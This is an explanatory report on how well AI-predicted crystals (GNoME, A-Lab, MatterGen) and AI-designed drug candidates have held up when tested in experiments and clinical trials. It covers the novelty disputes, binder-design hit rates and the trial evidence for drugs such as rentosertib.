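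DFT energies normally describe a crystal at absolute zero, but many syntheses need a furnace at around 1,000 °C. Schlesinger and colleagues compare two lanthanum compounds, LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃, which are 31 and 33 meV above the hull at absolute zero. Heating moves LaNb₃O₉ closer to the hull and LaGaO₃ further away. Even so, LaNb₃O₉ should be harder to make cleanly, because its ingredients have a much stronger tendency to form another compound, LaNbO₄. A chemist can't work out from the hull alone which ingredients to use or what else they might form.

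The omission that has caused most trouble is disorder. In many real crystals, two similar elements share the same positions at random, like red and white bricks that a careless builder has mixed in one wall. A standard DFT calculation needs a definite atom at every position in a small cell, so it describes a wall with a regular pattern. Heat favours the random version. If two elements share a position equally, the random arrangement lowers the free energy, which decides stability at a given temperature, by up to

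0.0862 × temperature in kelvin × ln 2

meV per shared position. At 1,000 °C (1,273 K), this comes to about 76 meV. Two elements that behave almost identically gain little from a regular pattern, so they will usually mix. The calculation may then describe a new, ordered crystal where a chemist would get a disordered one that has been in the textbooks for decades.

Stability does not make a compound useful, either. According to Helix (2026), a Northwestern University magazine, most AI-generated crystals will never form or have no desirable properties.

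### GNoME's list

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) generated more than a billion candidate materials by swapping elements in known crystals, sometimes replacing only some of an element's atoms. They also started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula.

A neural network estimated the energies of candidate materials. The team used DFT to recalculate the energies of those that looked stable, then added the results to the training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of tested candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80% when the network was given the structure, and from under 3% to 33% when it was given only a formula. In earlier searches, the share was about 1%.

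These confirmation rates are impressive, but they come from checking the predictions with another calculation. The team also recalculated some energies with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84% of the crystals with two or three elements still came out as stable. This tested whether the first method was precise enough, but both methods leave out temperature and disorder.

Experiments provided a better test. GNoME used data from March 2021 versions of databases, and chemists kept making crystals after that without knowing about its predictions. Merchant and colleagues found that 736 of these crystals matched GNoME structures.

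That is about 0.2% of the 381,000, but it isn't a success rate, because hardly anyone had tried to make the rest. The matches are good evidence that the method can find real crystals, but they don't show what share of the list is real, because chemists seldom publish failed attempts to make a compound.

Merchant and colleagues also acknowledged that the list was provisional. GNoME's discoveries had pushed at least 5,000 materials previously considered stable off the hull, and later discoveries could do the same to GNoME's materials.

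### An audit by two chemists

Google described the list as "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), went through the first 250 of 2,047 entries that GNoME's makers had published in more detail. They also picked ten at random from the full list, which by then had 384,870 entries.

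Some entries are chemically odd. TbSmF₃₀, for example, has far more fluorine than its metals can bind, and its structure contains fluorine molecules, which no known fluoride does. Others are impractical, including 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in minute quantities, and 23,529 compounds of technetium, neptunium and plutonium. These impractical compounds make up about 11% of the list, and anyone could remove them with a simple search.

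Artificial ordering was much more common. GNoME often put rare-earth metals such as terbium and samarium in separate positions, although their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. Ordering makes a crystal less symmetrical, so Cheetham and Seshadri checked the symmetry of the whole list, which gives stronger evidence than any single example. The most common type of symmetry among known crystals accounts for about 8% of them, but only 1.6% of GNoME's predictions.

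All ten random entries had structures that chemists already knew, usually in a more symmetrical form. One was Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁. Hafnium and zirconium are one of the most similar pairs of elements, and niobium is likely to mix with them too. Treating all three as one metal reduces the formula to that of a known compound, Zr₄Ir₂N.

Ten entries are enough to suggest that new structures are a minority, but not that they are rare. If one entry in four had a new structure, a random ten would contain none only 6% of the time. If one in ten did, a random ten would contain none 35% of the time, and the full list would have about 38,000 such entries.

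Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that GNoME had placed Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, a new combination of elements, in a well-known family of alloys. They had found no "strikingly novel compounds" but expected the list to contain some, and they considered the underlying approach sound. They objected mainly to Google's claim that it had expanded the number of stable materials known to humanity tenfold. In their view, a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful, and GNoME had produced a list of proposed compounds.

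### Seventeen days in A-Lab

A-Lab belongs to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues gave it 58 targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated and known materials. All were marked as theoretical, meaning they were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard collection of crystals that people have made. Berkeley Lab says the team also used some of GNoME's calculations.

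Software proposed recipes by analogy with published ones. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and recorded an X-ray pattern of the product. An algorithm then analyzed the pattern to assess whether the synthesis had worked and, if it hadn't, adjusted the conditions for another attempt. The team reported success with 41 of the 58 targets (71%), and with two more after human intervention. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the product by weight.

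Everything depended on the X-ray patterns. Evenly spaced layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, so each kind of crystal produces its own set of peaks. For layers a distance d apart, the first peak appears where

wavelength = 2 × d × sin(angle ÷ 2)

To identify a crystal, chemists use Rietveld refinement, in which software adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated diffraction peaks match the measured ones as closely as possible. This finds the best version of the supplied model, but a model of a different crystal might fit better.

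### What the patterns showed

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined all 43 products and concluded that none was a new material. The group, led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London, found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 products that A-Lab had classed as full successes.

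| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Model fits the pattern very poorly | 18 |
| Model used in the analysis differs from the prediction | 8 |
| No evidence that the elements are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ had two of these problems. In the predicted crystal, only every second layer contains nickel, so the layers repeat every 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With the usual X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, this produces a peak at 21.1 degrees. If magnesium and nickel mix at random, all the layers are alike on average, the repeat distance is half as long, and the peak disappears. A-Lab's X-ray pattern doesn't have this peak, and the model A-Lab fitted to the pattern was disordered.

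The size of the unit cell also points to a random mixture. The cell is 4.214 ångströms across in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in A-Lab's sample. The sample's value is about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's to nickel oxide's, as expected with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

In other cases the X-rays could hardly have distinguished the two possibilities. Five of the products were lead antimony oxides in which another metal replaces some of the antimony. Researchers had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. One of the replacement metals was tin, which has 50 electrons to antimony's 51. X-rays scatter from electrons, so the two elements look almost the same in the data. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the decisive peak would have been at 9.3 degrees, but A-Lab's measurements didn't go below 10.

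The novelty test made this error likely. The Materials Project contained no disordered compounds, so a known disordered crystal could appear there only in an ordered version, which the ICSD might not list. A-Lab would then treat the ordered version as a new target. When the robot made the known disordered compound, most of the peaks matched, and the algorithm counted it as a success. As with AI solutions to Erdős problems, a literature search revealed more than the automated check.

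Leeman and colleagues explain that a better overall fit score wouldn't have solved this, because a missing peak and a slightly wrong peak shape can worsen the score by the same amount, although the first may rule out the crystal and the second hardly matters. An expert decides which peaks are important by considering what else the sample could be. For example, the pattern for K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ had peaks that A-Lab's model didn't account for, but a mixture of two known compounds, one of them chromium oxide, did.

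Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had correctly made three of its targets, or 5%. Other researchers had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so A-Lab did not discover them. The GNoME team pointed out that its data ended in 2021, and Leeman and colleagues agreed that predicting compounds that others later made was a success for the predictions.

### The correction

Ceder's group conceded early on that A-Lab didn't meet human standards, but maintained that it could quickly show that a substance can be made, leaving chemists to improve the synthesis. More than two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, in which they state that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

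Szymanski and colleagues also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. The team removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive.

The dispute over novelty is therefore largely settled in the critics' favour. The two sides still disagree widely about how many targets A-Lab made. Its own team counts 36, while Leeman and colleagues count three. The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they didn't claim their own fits were definitive. The original data could well show that some of A-Lab's poor fits were better than they looked.

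Better X-ray data can't reveal an arrangement of tin and antimony that X-rays barely detect. Much of the disagreement is probably about whether a disordered crystal with the right formula counts as the target. Leeman and colleagues say it doesn't, because ordering can change a compound's magnetic and electrical behaviour. Their standard is right when the predicted property depends on the ordering. A-Lab's count is more reasonable if the aim is only to test whether a recipe gives the right elements in the right basic structure.

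### MatterGen's one compound

GNoME mostly altered known crystals and filtered the results. MatterGen starts with a random arrangement and gradually refines the elements, their positions and the shape of the unit cell. Users can also specify a target property, such as hardness. Claudio Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft used MatterGen to propose TaCr₂O₆ as a very hard material, and chemists made a sample from chromium metal and tantalum oxide. The sample's resistance to compression was 169 gigapascals, within 20% of the prediction.

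Zeni and colleagues knew about disorder and reported that tantalum and chromium shared positions in their sample, but they still presented the compound as new. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that it is essentially a compound first reported in 1971, which contains equal amounts of the two metals. The oxygen atoms seem to be in different places, but rotating one crystal by 90 degrees makes the two structures the same. The old compound was in the reference data that Microsoft used to check for novelty, and ordered versions of it were in MatterGen's training data.

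The two compounds do have different formulas. The predicted one has two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom, so tantalum makes up a third of the metal atoms, compared with half in the known one. Juelsholt reanalysed Microsoft's X-ray data and found that tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms in the sample, which is closer to the known compound than to the prediction. He traced the difference to a setting in the original analysis that treated the atoms as motionless. This is physically impossible, and assuming it distorts the estimate of how many atoms of each element share a position. His model also fitted the data better, and put the leftover chromium oxide at 10% of the sample instead of 2%.

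Juelsholt admits his figure could be wrong too, because Microsoft didn't describe the instrument in enough detail to correct for its effects. He recommends measuring the sample again, which would be an easy way to determine the composition.

It wouldn't settle whether the compound is new. Tantalum and chromium form a continuous series of oxides with this structure, from no tantalum up to about 65%, and nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen generated. Slightly changing the proportions would produce endless new compounds in this sense. Juelsholt would count a new composition in a known series as a discovery if it had better properties, but the 1971 compound resists compression slightly more, at 181 gigapascals. His case against calling TaCr₂O₆ a discovery is convincing, but one compound is little evidence of how often MatterGen repeats known materials. Juelsholt checked its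 other published predictions and identified no more repeats, apart from some iron-based oxides that Zeni and colleagues had already described as probable ordered versions of disordered crystals.

### Choosing what to make

Several groups have trained AI models to predict whether a given crystal can be made, so that chemists can try the most likely ones first. The training data include many successful syntheses but few failed ones. Developers generally measure what share of known materials their models accept as makeable, and report 80 to 90%. A model that accepted everything would score 100% on this test. In terms of the filter formula, the developers know the share of true claims that pass, but not the share of false claims that do.

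Schlesinger and colleagues found a partial way around the missing failures. They scored recipes with

score = w₀ × reaction energy + w₁ × primary competition + w₂ × secondary competition

where the w's are weights that the user chooses. Primary competition is the tendency of the ingredients to form something else, and secondary competition is the tendency of the finished compound to react with leftover ingredients. A lower score is better. The published recipe for LaGaO₃ scores 40 and the one for LaNb₃O₉ scores 102. Of 2,495 successful recipes from the literature, 92% scored below 100, so a compound whose best possible recipe scores above that is unlikely to be easy to make.

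They then had another AI model generate 2,673 new oxides. Only 1,057 were within 100 meV of the hull, and about 60% of those had no recipe that scored below 100. Roughly 420 oxides, or 16% of the total, met both limits. Four recent prediction models tended to give the other oxides better odds of being made than these calculations justify, though some rated the least stable ones lower. The limits aren't strict, and chemists have made compounds outside them. But a chemist who relied on the models' predictions would probably spend a lot of time on failed syntheses.

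Progress on disorder has been slower. Methods for calculating disordered crystals exist, but they take too much computing to run on hundreds of thousands of candidates. Cheetham and Seshadri suggested a less demanding approach that builds in the knowledge that certain elements, such as the rare earths, are nearly interchangeable. Software could then treat those elements as the same when comparing a prediction with known crystals, as the two chemists did by hand with hafnium and zirconium. That would probably catch many false discoveries before anyone tried to make the materials. It might also discard a few crystals that really are ordered, but that seems acceptable when the list is so long.

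Automatic reading of X-ray patterns still needs expert supervision. Leeman and colleagues wanted software that compares each pattern with known compounds and with both ordered and disordered models. They also suggested growing small single crystals where possible, since these give much less ambiguous results than powders. To get a reliable answer for its correction, A-Lab's team reanalysed the patterns manually.

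### From hundreds to hundreds of thousands

*From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review of AI for inorganic materials, contrasts millions of predicted structures with only several hundred that people had made. An exact count would be hard to keep because a chemist may make one of GNoME's crystals without knowing GNoME had predicted it. Proper characterisation also takes more than matching formulas. Chemical societies usually want evidence of a new compound's composition and structure, and the standard measurements average over the whole sample, so they can mislead if it isn't pure.

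Merchant and Cubuk (2023) point out in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that each new stable crystal may take months of painstaking experiments. If the average were three months, GNoME's 381,000 crystals would take one chemist about 95,000 years. If three months of a chemist's time cost $25,000, salaries alone would come to about $9.5 billion.

A-Lab worked through 58 targets in 17 days. At that speed it would need about 300 years for the whole list, and a hundred such laboratories would still need about three years. If an expert needed one working day to check the pattern for each target, keeping up with A-Lab would take about five experts, and more if they also checked the failed attempts.

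Few people want the whole list, however. Merchant and colleagues picked out 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which could serve in solid batteries. A-Lab could attempt that many in about five months. Cheetham and Seshadri doubted that the examples in the paper would work well in batteries, because the ingredients that let lithium move easily also tend to break down in use. Having a battery chemist review the 528 first would take days and could save months of furnace time.

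The original A-Lab also worked in ordinary air, which ruins many of the most interesting lithium compounds. A newer version, which Ceder and colleagues describe in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), makes and measures powders inside a sealed, air-free chamber, so it can handle more compounds. AI agents plan its experiments. The team has used it to search a family of lithium halides for a better conductor for batteries, a goal that doesn't depend on claiming that any compound is new. Lee, Yoo and colleagues write in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (2026) that similar laboratories have had a limited effect so far, partly because each covers a narrow range of tasks and they don't work together well.

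## AI-proposed drug candidates and the wait for clinical evidence

A chemist can often find out within days whether a predicted crystal forms, but checking a drug candidate takes years because people have to use it long enough to show whether it helps them. In a day or two, AI can now design molecules that stick to a chosen protein, and a laboratory can test each one for about $200. Yet as of October 2026, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026).

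### From a molecule to a medicine

Most drugs work by binding to a protein in the body, called the target, and changing what it does. A binding assay measures whether a molecule sticks to the target. Researchers then test the molecule in cells and animals to find out whether it has a useful effect, reaches the right tissue and is safe enough to give to people. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dose, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group.

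AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the FDA's typical figures for each phase of human trials. The price of a binding test comes from *How to Design Antibodies*, a guide by the computational biologist Naughton. The other costs, and the figures for animal tests, come from a 2010 model by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. The model's figures are old, so they are mainly useful for comparing one stage with another.

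| Stage | Tested on | Usual time | Cost per candidate | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding assay | The target protein | A few weeks | $119–215 | Varies widely |
| Final cell and animal tests | Cells and animals | About 1 year | $5 million | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 20–100 people | Several months | $15 million | 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | $40 million | 33% |
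| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | $150 million | 25–30% |

Taking the middle of the range for phase 3, the share of candidates that get from the final animal tests to the end of phase 3 is

0.69 × 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 = 0.044

Of 1,000 candidates that start the animal tests, 690 reach phase 1, 483 reach phase 2, 159 reach phase 3, and 44 pass it. Those 44 are 6.4% of the candidates that reach phase 1. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review, says regulators approve about 7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1, so the overall figure is about right. Other estimates place more of the losses in phase 1 and fewer in phase 3.

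Each success requires about 16 candidates to enter phase 1, 11 to enter phase 2, and three or four to enter phase 3. At the 2010 prices, those trials would cost about $1.2 billion, including roughly $1 billion for candidates that fail.

AI has mostly sped up the work before clinical trials. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time from choosing a target to nominating a candidate at three to five years. The company Insilico Medicine reports doing it in 18 months for its lung drug rentosertib. But the trials have become slower. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, reports a median of ten years for clinical development in 2025 in *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). It attributes the slowdown to slow enrolment, longer trials and gaps between them.

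If the early work fell from four years to a year and a half and the trials still took ten, the total would fall 18%, from 14 years to 11.5. Some of the ten years is administrative work, which better software might shorten. The rest depends on how fast patients sign up and their disease progresses.

### Contests to design a binder

Drug companies traditionally screen millions of more or less random compounds, and fewer than 1% succeed, according to *Latent-X* (2025). The company that published the paper sells an alternative, in which AI designs a new protein to fit the target. Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss laboratory that tests such proteins for a fee, has run several open contests for designers.

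In a 2024 contest, people designed proteins to bind EGFR, a protein involved in many cancers. *Crowdsourced Protein Design* reports that they submitted over 1,800 designs and that a laboratory tested 601 of them. Cradle's *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity* reports that only two of the 400 designs tested in the second round bound more tightly than cetuximab, an existing cancer drug. Cradle made one of the two, starting from cetuximab.

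Designing from scratch has improved quickly since then. For *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Anthropic gave two of its models a 16,000-word protocol and the names of 16 targets. The models chose which part of each target to bind, ran open-source design tools, and ranked 30 designs per target in each run, with no human help on scientific decisions. One target clumped and gave no usable results. Two outside laboratories found that 354 of 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets bound, or 27%.

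Adaptyv had held contests for six of these targets, which allows a rough comparison. The contest figures cover only proteins designed from scratch.

| Target | Contest designs that bound | Claude's designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 36 of 94 (38%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| RBX1 | 9 of 245 (4%) | 28 of 90 (31%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 69 of 666 (10%) | 19 of 90 (21%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 6 of 100 (6%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |
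| EGFR | 20 of 284 (7%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 106 (1%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |

The models had an advantage because their reading list included results from four of the contests. The contests also accepted entries from beginners. Even so, the choice of target matters more than who designs for it. Claude's designs for TREM2 succeeded 80% of the time, but none of its 90 designs for the bacterial protein MBP bound to it, although other researchers had already designed binders for that protein.

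The hit rate determines what a binder costs, since

testing cost per binder = price per test ÷ hit rate

At Adaptyv's prices and a hit rate of 27%, one hit costs about $440 to $800. At the 1% hit rate Naughton reports for the popular tool BoltzGen on the Nipah target, one hit costs about $12,000 to $21,500. Both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of a phase 1 trial.

Binding assays also give wrong results. The two laboratories in the Anthropic study both measured 1,235 designs and disagreed about 136 of them, or 11%. One reason is that one laboratory fixed each design to a sensor by itself, while the other first attached it to part of an antibody. This isn't a serious problem when a second test is so cheap, but a single positive result is weaker evidence than it looks.

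Researchers can test far more designs by pooling them. *mBER* describes screening more than a million designs for small antibody fragments against 145 targets, with success against 45% of the targets. In the Bits to Binders contest, researchers built 12,000 designs into immune cells and looked for cells that multiplied when exposed to CD20, a protein found on some blood cancers. This test is harder and more useful than a binding test because the protein has to make a living cell respond. Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues report 707 successes, or 6%, in *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*. Individual teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%.

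### What the confidence scores predict

In Naughton's example of a full campaign, a computer generates 50,000 designs and a laboratory tests the best 50, for about $16,000 in all. The computer therefore rejects 999 of every 1,000 designs before anyone makes them. Designers usually choose with the help of a model that predicts how a design and its target fit together and gives a confidence score for the prediction. One common score, ipTM, runs from 0 to 1 and measures confidence in the position of one protein relative to the other. A related score, ipSAE, is better at picking out designs that bind.

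*Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* compared more than 200 measures for predicting which designed proteins will bind their targets, using 3,766 designs that laboratories had already tested. The best was a version of ipSAE, whose average precision was 1.4 times that of an older score. Average precision measures how well a ranking puts the real binders near the top. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly equal to the share of designs that bind for a random one.

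Shanehsazzadeh found that combining three models' scores gave an average precision of 0.52, compared with 0.31 expected by chance. Claude had ranked its designs largely by such scores, and the practical benefit was clear.

| Designs tested per target | Share that bound |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 49% |
| Top 5 | 44% |
| Top 10 | 39% |
| All 30 | 28% |

These figures probably understate how useful the scores are, because Claude had already used the scores to throw out the worst designs. But the scores did little to predict the complete failure of the designs for MBP. Those designs scored nearly as well as the ones for VEGF-A, where 54 of 90 bound. Among designs that bound, higher scores were only weakly associated with tighter binding.

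Other work has found an even weaker connection. Bozkurt, in *Beyond Structure and Affinity*, reanalysed the EGFR and CD20 contests and concluded that structural scores don't reliably predict which designs will succeed. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared one model's confidence with measured binding in three sets of designed proteins. The correlations were 0.02, −0.03 and −0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The last figure comes from only 15 proteins, which the researchers had selected for high confidence. With so few proteins and such similar scores, it doesn't show that higher confidence predicts worse binding, but it's a good reason not to read much into small differences between high scores.

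Similar scores matter in virtual screening, where a program ranks a large library of small molecules by how well each should fit the target. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) looked at cases in which models had proposed both right and wrong positions for the same molecule. Choosing the position with the highest confidence score was right 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random. The scores were more useful for deciding which final predictions to trust. A right prediction had a higher score than a wrong one about three times in four.

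Even if binding could be predicted perfectly, most of the work of developing a drug would remain. Shaywitz (2026) points out in *AI in Drug R&D* that public databases contain over a million molecules known to act on some biological target, but only thousands of drugs have reached the market. A drug also has to avoid binding other proteins, survive in the body and reach the right tissue. Checking whether an antibody binds other proteins means buying each one for $300 to $1,000, and Naughton notes that nobody knows in advance which ones to try. For animal tests, the drug usually also has to bind the animal's version of the target. A laboratory tried 233 Claude binders on the mouse version, and 130 bound it.

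### Existing drugs for new diseases

AI systems can also suggest new uses for existing drugs, which is called repurposing. Doctors already know a lot about the safety of these drugs, which could shorten the path to clinical use. However, two well-known examples from 2025 were tested only in cells.

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of AI agents that propose research ideas and criticise one another's. In *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), Gottweis and colleagues asked it for drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Researchers tested some of its suggestions on leukaemia cells in a laboratory. Several slowed the cells' growth, including binimetinib, which doctors already prescribe for melanoma, and KIRA6, an experimental compound.

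Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, worked on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris, suggested drugs to try, and analysed the results after people ran the experiments. Its best candidate was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, which made cultured retinal cells take up more debris.

These are reasonable grounds for more experiments, but they don't show whether another laboratory would see the same effects. Cells in a dish are also a poor substitute for a patient, and few of the many substances that kill leukaemia cells in a dish become treatments. Ripasudil's safety record doesn't fully apply to treating the retina, which is at the back of the eye, because people take the drug as eye drops for a problem near the front.

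If a repurposed drug could go straight to phase 2, its chance of getting through phase 3 would be about 9% by the FDA's figures (0.33 × 0.275), compared with 6% for a drug starting in phase 1. That gain is useful, and skipping phase 1 saves time, but the drug would still have to pass the two hardest phases.

### Success rates in trials

The most widely cited figures on AI-discovered drugs in trials come from a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues. They found 75 such drugs that had entered trials since 2015, from more than 100 companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports the study's results as 21 successes among the 24 drugs that had finished phase 1 (87.5%) and four among the 10 that had finished phase 2 (40%).

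With so few drugs, chance alone could have a large effect on the success rates. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 69% to 96% for phase 1 and 17% to 69% for phase 2. The phase 1 interval is above the historical range of 40 to 65% that reviews of the study often quote, but it just includes the FDA's figure of 70%. The phase 2 interval is consistent with AI either doubling or halving the success rate.

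The sample was also mixed, including vaccines, new molecules for old targets, and repurposed drugs. A repurposed drug has often been through a phase 1 trial already, so it should be more likely to pass another. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from the chemist Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely whoever designs the drug.

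Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, partly addresses this by comparing AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed phase 1, which he calls a substantial advantage. In phase 2 they did about as well as the others, and too few had finished phase 3 to compare. Success rates for the industry as a whole hadn't changed. IQVIA checked that each programme used AI, which makes the sample more trustworthy but also small. It doesn't seem to have matched programmes by how well understood their targets were, so Bender's objection still applies.

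A more recent count, from the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, found 117 AI-enabled treatments from 63 companies in human trials, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Sixty had completed phase 1 and only eight had completed phase 2, though completing a phase doesn't mean passing it. Other trackers, which use their own definitions, list more than 170 programmes.

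Some of the drugs failed on safety and others on benefit. Schrödinger, which designs drugs by computer simulation, stopped work on a cancer drug in August 2025 after two patients died in phase 1 from effects of the treatment. BenevolentAI's eczema drug was safe in a trial with 91 adults, but it did not measurably reduce their itching or inflammation. A drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics had found with AI failed to get beyond an early trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

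### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the strongest example so far of AI choosing the target as well as designing the drug. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills many patients within a few years. Insilico's software identified a protein, TNIK, as a cause of the scarring, then generated molecules to block it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* gives a cost of about $150,000 for this early work, but warns that the figure comes from the industry. The drug then went through animal tests and a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers, both described in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

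The phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients at 21 hospitals and clinics in China to take 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. Each group had 17 or 18 people. The main purpose was to test safety, and side effects were about equally common in all groups. The more exciting result was for forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease gets worse.

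| Group | Average change after 12 weeks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, 60 mg once a day | +98.4 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 mL |
| Placebo | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 mL |

The difference between the 60 mg group and placebo is 119 mL. Patients generally notice a change of about 80 mL, so this would be a real benefit. But the intervals in the trial's report in *Nature Medicine* (2025) are very wide. If the two groups are independent, a rough interval for the difference runs from −11 to +248 mL, which includes zero. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the improvement over placebo statistically significant, but the published intervals don't support that. The 60 mg group also had the best result of three small groups, and the best of several small groups tends to look better than it really is.

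The result easily justified a larger trial. Insilico announced a phase 3 trial in July 2026 and gave the first patient the drug on 9 September. It plans to enrol about 320 people and treat each for 52 weeks. If half of them get a placebo and results vary as much between patients as before, the interval would be about a third as wide, narrow enough to confirm an effect of 119 mL if it is real. No patient can finish treatment before September 2027, and faster computing can't shorten that wait. The year of treatment alone will take two thirds as long as the drug's entire discovery did.

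### REC-994

REC-994 shows why a small phase 2 result needs confirmation. Its developer, Recursion, uses software to compare images of diseased cells before and after treatment, and picked the drug for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. The phase 2 trial divided 62 patients among two doses and a placebo. Half of the patients on the higher dose had smaller lesions afterwards, compared with 28% on placebo.

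With about 20 people in each group, that gap amounts to only four or five patients. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that the trial found the drug safe, with little evidence that it worked, and that Recursion's shares fell sharply. Recursion kept following patients who stayed on the drug, but the early trend didn't last. In May 2025 the company dropped REC-994, along with two other drugs it had been testing in patients.

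Recursion was right to wait for the longer data and then stop developing REC-994. A phase 3 trial might have cost well over $100 million and led to the same conclusion. Rentosertib's trial groups were no larger than REC-994's, so its lung result could fade in the same way.

### Zasocitinib and the AI label

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In June 2026 it beat an approved rival in a phase 3 trial, and AIAIAI.FYI expects the FDA to decide on it in early 2027. People may well call it the first AI-discovered drug.

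Zasocitinib has a much weaker claim to that title than rentosertib. Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began work on it around 2016, with a target that scientists already knew was important in the disease. According to IntuitionLabs, they mainly used free energy perturbation, which simulates the forces between atoms to calculate how a small change to a molecule would affect its binding. Nimbus also used some machine learning. Approval would be very good evidence that computers can help chemists design a better molecule for a known target, but almost no evidence that AI can work out which targets cause disease.

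It would also have taken about 11 years from the start of the project to the FDA's decision, so good computational design didn't make development especially quick.

### Better drugs or a longer queue

Both sides of the debate over AI drugs broadly accept the numbers above. Optimists emphasise phase 1 because, if AI-enabled drugs pass it more often and then do as well as others in phase 2, a larger share of them should reach patients. Roland makes this argument and adds that if AI were only pushing weak drugs through phase 1, AI-enabled drugs should be failing phase 2 more often than others, which hasn't happened.

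Sceptics reply that phase 1 was never the main obstacle. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while phase 2 tests whether acting on its target helps patients with the disease. AI has plenty of data to learn from about molecules, but much less about which targets matter. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), an article led by Bender in a leading journal, calls the clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz, a co-author of the Bender article, says their modelling found that improving phase 2 success would help most.

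At the FDA's pass rates, about 6% of drug candidates succeed in all three trial phases, and that share would rise only to 9% even if every candidate passed phase 1. If AI raised the phase 1 pass rate from 70% to 87%, then of every 100 candidates, 17 more would go on to phase 2, five or six more would go on to phase 3, and one or two more would succeed, bringing the overall share to about 8%. Doubling the phase 2 rate to 66%, with phase 1 still at 70%, would raise the share to nearly 13%.

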